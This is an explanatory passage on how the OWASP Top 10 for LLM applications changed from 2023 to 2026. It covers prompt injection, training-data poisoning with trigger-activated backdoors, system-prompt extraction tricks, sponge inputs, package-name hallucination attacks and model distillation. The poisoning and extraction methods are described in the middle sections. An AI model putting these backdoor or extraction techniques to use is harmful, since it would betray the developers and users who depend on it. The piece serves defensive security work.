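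OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clear cases reach a public database. According to the report, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, "the public count understates the risk". This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or if victims did not notice them. OWASP refers to the money that "mature teams" spend on defense, but plenty of applications come from teams that are not mature. If injection were as dangerous as its rank implies, one would expect many cases from those teams, unless they also fail to detect or report attacks.

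The way people record incidents may better explain the low count. The volunteers had organised the list largely by faults, whereas incident reports usually describe the damage. Someone who reports the spam attack may write that an assistant sent unauthorised emails and never learn about the hidden instructions, and a classifier would then sort the case under agency. Every successful injection leads to some other harm, so the injection entry is particularly likely to lose cases this way. If this explanation is right, the low count shows little about how often injection starts an attack.

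The word "incident" is also used broadly. Vulnerability databases list flaws found in products, whether or not an attacker ever used them. A separate public collection, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, defines the word even more broadly. It includes attacks that researchers have only demonstrated, and has an entry for each test in garak, a program that checks models for weaknesses. Counts from such sources therefore partly measure what researchers choose to look for.

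The case for keeping injection first therefore rests mainly on the 2023 argument that every application that reads outside text is exposed to it. Wilson told ReversingLabs that when the list debuted, injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care. He remembers the period as more optimistic than the documents were. The spring drafts did advise filtering prompts, but v0.9 had already dropped that advice. Invicti quotes the 2026 report's main recommendation, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", which continues the advice of the first edition.

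### Output handling, agency and plugins after 2023

The other three entries changed places considerably:

| Entry | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Plugin design | 7 | No entry | No entry |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Output handling fell furthest in the ranking, although its substance hardly changed at first. In the 2025 edition, OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* has a new name but keeps much of the old wording. It still contrasts the weakness with Overreliance, although no entry had that name any more. In 2026 OWASP widened the entry to cover control codes that affect a developer's terminal and programs that automatically load links from a model's answer, as in the image trick of 2023.

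Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell "because everything above it got more urgent, not because output handling got safe". That caution is reasonable, but any entry that falls in a ranking falls relative to others, and the remark does not explain why this one fell so far. Voters may have considered the problem important but manageable, because developers have known for decades how to encode and validate text.

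Excessive agency rose because developers gave models more to do. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began. By 2026, he said, agents with memory, access to files and permission to act had become the norm. Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, said in OWASP's announcement that expert judgment and the record of incidents agreed most clearly on this entry.

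Wilson's advice on agents has changed little since the first edition. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) lists four measures from one of Wilson's columns: read-only tools, requests under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval of actions that are hard to reverse. All four were already in the 2023 entry. Constantin also notes that Wilson works for Exabeam, a security vendor.

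Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the entry's high rank. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting it could make it less secure. He also argued that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it anew each time it runs. This second point is a problem for approval steps but less of a problem for limits on access, since a read-only login works even if nobody can predict what the agent will try. OWASP does not object to agency itself, and a repair agent's access is excessive only if it goes beyond what the repairs require.

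OWASP dropped the plugin entry in 2025. Its list of working groups for that edition has none for plugins, and the entry did not return in the 2026 ranking reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. According to Elevate Consult's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP merged the entry into Excessive Agency and Improper Output Handling. This is a consultancy's interpretation, but it fits the 2023 text. Passing unchecked text from a model to a plugin is a case of insecure output handling, and a plugin that acts with too much authority is a case of excessive agency.

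## The entries on data, supply chain, overload, disclosure, overreliance and model theft

The other six entries of the first edition cover risks that remain even when a developer limits what a model can do with a stranger's email. For example, someone may have tampered with the model's training data, a few users may run up an enormous bill, or the model may repeat something confidential. OWASP wrote the list for people who build applications, but some of the six apply mainly to companies that train their own models.

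### LLM03: Training Data Poisoning

Training data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. The attacker may want to bias the model, make it less capable or plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In version 1.1, OWASP names three stages at which this can happen. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous body of general text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. The third stage, embedding, turns text into lists of numbers that a program can process.

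A language model learns to continue text by imitating its training data. If nonsense follows a rare phrase in enough documents, the model learns that pattern too. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal this, because the testers do not know the phrase.

OWASP mentions two ways to plant such documents in web data. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes a page after the makers of a dataset have checked it, for instance by buying an expired domain. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before someone makes a scheduled copy, leaving moderators no time to undo the change.

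OWASP did not say how many documents an attacker would need. Researchers studying pre-training had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents in the training data, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

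Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The experiments have limits, since 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial chatbot and gibberish is a mild form of harm. Another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened with further training on clean data.

The result still affects how to read OWASP's advice to filter training data in order to "control volume of falsified data". If a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack, filtering helps only when it leaves fewer than that number. A filter that removes nine out of ten of an attacker's 2,500 documents still leaves 250.

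OWASP's more basic measure is to verify and record where the data came from. This is feasible for a company that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 of its own support conversations, but nearly impossible for one that collects text from the whole web. Even the support conversations are a risk if the company adds new ones automatically, because anything a customer writes can then become training data.

### LLM05: Supply Chain Vulnerabilities

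Most developers don't pre-train their own models, so for them a poisoned model is a supplier problem. The Supply Chain Vulnerabilities entry covers weaknesses in anything that others provide, including software packages, datasets, plugins and models. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker poisons a public model for economic analysis so it generates fake news, then offers it on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face.

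The best documented case in the entry involves an ordinary software package. The daily test version of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, depended on a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept on its own server. As PyTorch (2022) explained, someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The installation program gave PyPI precedence, so people who used it to install the test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 received the attacker's package. The malicious code ran only if a program explicitly loaded the package. It gathered login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and sent them to an outside server. Users of the stable version were not affected.

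OWASP's other real case is less accurate. In version 1.1, OWASP writes that an attacker exploited a vulnerable Python library in "the first Open AI data breach". OpenAI mentions no attacker in its account and traces the leak to a bug in redis-py, a library that fetches temporarily stored user data. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its answer stayed in a shared connection, and the next user could receive it. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a server change that caused many more cancellations. Some users saw the titles of other people's chats. The bug may also have exposed names, addresses and partial card details of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window.

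This was still a supply chain failure, but the two cases need different defences. Checking the origin of packages would have helped against the false torchtriton but not in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI had the genuine library.

OWASP's main preventive measure is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a signed inventory of every component in a program. When someone finds a flaw in a package, a company with an SBOM can quickly check whether it uses that package. OWASP warned, however, that SBOMs did not yet cover models or datasets. It gave no reason, but SBOMs were designed for packages, which have a name, a publisher and a version that people can look up in a list of known flaws. A model is a file of numbers whose behaviour depends on its training data, and a version number doesn't describe that data.

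The warning does not fit well with the same document's advice on poisoning, which recommends a "Machine Learning Bill of Materials" and links to version 1.5 of CycloneDX, OWASP's own inventory format. A format for listing models already existed, so LLM05 was either out of date or meant that suppliers were not yet using it. That summer John Sotiropoulos of the core team told Infosecurity Magazine about a proposal in the US Army to make an AI bill of materials compulsory.

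OWASP advised developers to rely on digital signatures for outside models in the meantime. A signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher's training data was clean.

### LLM04: Model Denial of Service

In a denial of service attack, the attacker keeps a system so busy that other people cannot use it. Language models are easy targets because each answer takes a lot of computation, and some answers take far more than others. Developers who rent a model usually pay by the amount of text it processes, so an attack can also run up their bill, even if the provider keeps the service running.

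Several of OWASP's examples involve the context window, the most text a model can handle at once, counting both input and output. An attacker can repeatedly send inputs that just fit in the window, so that each request uses nearly the maximum amount of computation. In another scenario, the user asks a harmless question, but a web page that the application reads causes the application to request many more pages.

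Even a short input can take a lot of computation to process. OWASP cites research on "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model do as much work as possible. According to the summary in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), such inputs increased energy use and delay about 30-fold in language models whose inner workings the attacker could see. The researchers also attacked a commercial translation service without that access, and a single input raised its response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

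Part of the explanation is how a model splits text into pieces. A common word may be one piece, but a strange string of letters of the same length becomes many, and the model has to process each one. The experiments predate ChatGPT, so the exact figures may not apply to current chatbots.

OWASP recommends limiting how many requests each user can send and how much computation each request can use. The second limit matters more against sponge examples, because one request that uses as much computation as 30 normal ones still counts as one towards the first limit. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition goes further and calls for spending caps and limits based on the amount of text processed. Invicti's explanation is that counting requests is no longer sufficient, though the sponge results suggest that it was never sufficient.

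### LLM06: Sensitive Information Disclosure

Sensitive Information Disclosure occurs when an application reveals confidential data in its answers. The model may have memorised the data in training, or the application may have fetched it from a database and failed to filter the answer. This can happen without an attacker. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user who asks an innocent question receives another user's data.

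Users also give models confidential data. OWASP's references include an article about Samsung employees who pasted company secrets into ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. The secrets had left the company even if the model never repeated them. If the operator trains later models on such conversations, those models could repeat the secrets. OWASP therefore tells application owners to remove sensitive data before training and to let users opt out of having their data used.

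A developer can add a line such as "never reveal salaries" to the system prompt. OWASP writes that such restrictions can help somewhat, but that the model may not always follow them and prompt injection can get around them. If the salaries are in the text that the model receives, a user may still obtain them by asking for a table of "example data" or a translation of everything above.

Secrets in the system prompt itself, such as a database password, have the same weakness. When it announced the 2025 list, OWASP (2024) said that many applications had been built on the assumption that their prompts were safely isolated, and that recent incidents had shown this assumption to be wrong.

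The better protection is to keep data away from the model unless the current user may see it. OWASP advises against training a model on information that only the most privileged users may see if less privileged users will also use the model. Unlike a database, a model cannot check a person's permissions before it returns something it has memorised. A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about salaries should therefore keep the salary records in a database and have the application fetch only those that the person asking may read.

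### LLM09: Overreliance

Version 1.1 redefined overreliance as people or systems trusting a false answer without checking it. In OWASP's most concrete scenario, a coding assistant recommends a software package that does not exist, and a developer, trusting it, installs a malicious package.

OWASP left out a step here, since nobody can install a package that does not exist. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes the missing step. Attackers test popular coding assistants, note which package names the assistants often invent, and publish malicious packages under those names. The attack depends on the assistants repeating the same invented names, because otherwise an attacker would not know which ones to register.

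OWASP mainly recommends checking the model's answers against trusted outside sources. For packages, a company could allow only those that someone has reviewed, or at least check who published a package and how long ago. Checking only that the name exists is not enough, because an attacker may have registered it.

Some people doubted that Overreliance belonged on a list of vulnerabilities. Chris Hughes had already raised the point when he commented on the spring draft. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that Overreliance and Excessive Agency "can sound more like psychological biases than technical vulnerabilities". The objection is that the software has no flaw an engineer could patch, because it produced plausible text as its makers intended and a person failed to check it. Trusting an outdated manual or a bad search result is not usually called a vulnerability either.

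Wilson replied to the magazine, "Because LLMs are based on human language databases, these become relevant threats." A model learns from people who knew what they were writing about, which may explain why its mistakes are so convincing. His reply does not explain why the fault lies with the software rather than the reader.

Overreliance can be a flaw in the application as well as a mistake by its user. In OWASP's first example, the model's false information causes harm because the developer built the system "without proper checks and balances". The developer decides whether an application shows its sources, tests code before offering it, or acts on an answer without review. OWASP's definition also includes systems that rely on a model. If a program installs a recommended package automatically, the error doesn't depend on a careless reader. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also includes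 systems in its definition and calls overreliance a vulnerability.

A later case, which OWASP describes in the 2025 entry, also weakens the objection. Air Canada was successfully sued after its chatbot gave travellers false information. A customer has good reason to believe what an airline's own chatbot says about that airline. The objection is more convincing when a programmer copies code from a general chatbot into a product, because the programmer is responsible for checking the code. OWASP put both situations into one entry, although only the first is clearly a weakness in an LLM application.

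### LLM10: Model Theft

OWASP uses "model theft" for two different things. One is stealing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. An outsider may break into the company's storage, or an employee may leak the files. Whoever has them can run the model without paying the owner and search it for weaknesses without the owner noticing. OWASP's references include reports from March 2023 that Meta's LLaMA model had leaked online. The main protections, as for other valuable files, are strict access controls, strong authentication and regular checks of who has opened the files.

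In the other kind of theft, the attacker sends a model many questions through its ordinary interface and uses the answers to train another model. OWASP notes that the copy will be incomplete and that some of the collected answers will be wrong. It adds that researchers use the method legitimately, and cites Alpaca, a Stanford model trained on the answers of an OpenAI model. Restricting access to the weights does not prevent this theft, because the attacker does not need them. OWASP suggests limits on requests, software that detects unusual patterns of queries, and watermarks, which are hidden patterns that help an owner recognise the model's output.

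Training on another model's answers is now usually called distillation. OpenAI and other American developers have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. OWASP described the technique in 2023 under "model theft", a strong term for what may be only a breach of contract.

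A developer who only rents a model doesn't hold its weights, so protecting them is the provider's job. But a competitor might still use the application to imitate a version the developer has paid to fine-tune. Someone might also try to copy the provider's model by sending thousands of questions through the application, and the developer would have to pay for those queries and might have to explain them to the provider. In both cases the developer's best defence is to limit use, as it is against overload.

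### The six entries in the later editions

| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Training Data Poisoning | 4 Data and Model Poisoning | 5 Data and Model Poisoning |
| 4 Model Denial of Service | 10 Unbounded Consumption | 6 Unbounded Consumption |
| 5 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3 Supply Chain | 4 Supply Chain |
| 6 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
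| 9 Overreliance | 9 Misinformation | 7 Misinformation |
| 10 Model Theft | Part of Unbounded Consumption | Part of Unbounded Consumption |

The poisoning and supply chain entries kept their subjects and moved only a place or two at a time. Disclosure rose the most, from sixth to second. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* linked the rise to the growing use of AI. In 2025, the warning about system prompts became a separate entry, System Prompt Leakage. In 2026, OWASP renamed it Hidden Context Exposure and extended it to everything the model receives that the user cannot see, such as descriptions of its tools. Invicti quotes the advice to assume that such material "is discoverable".

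Overreliance became Misinformation in the 2025 edition, where OWASP treats overreliance as "a related issue" that makes the effects of false information worse. The new name places the fault in the model's output instead of the reader's judgment, which answers part of the old objection. Many practitioners may still share that objection, since Invicti reports that they voted Misinformation near the bottom of the 2026 list, although it ranked near the top in the incident data.

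OWASP also merged the overload and theft entries into Unbounded Consumption, although its announcement of the 2025 list described the new entry only as an expansion of Denial of Service. Three of the seven examples in OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* concern copying a model or extracting its weights. The entry covers applications that let users make "excessive and uncontrolled" use of a model, and copying a model through its interface fits that description well. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 entry still includes model cloning.

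The theft of weights by an intruder or an employee does not fit, because copying the files requires no queries to the model. OWASP kept the 2023 advice on access controls but dropped the examples of the break-in and the disgruntled employee. The first edition therefore describes this danger more clearly for companies that train their own models.
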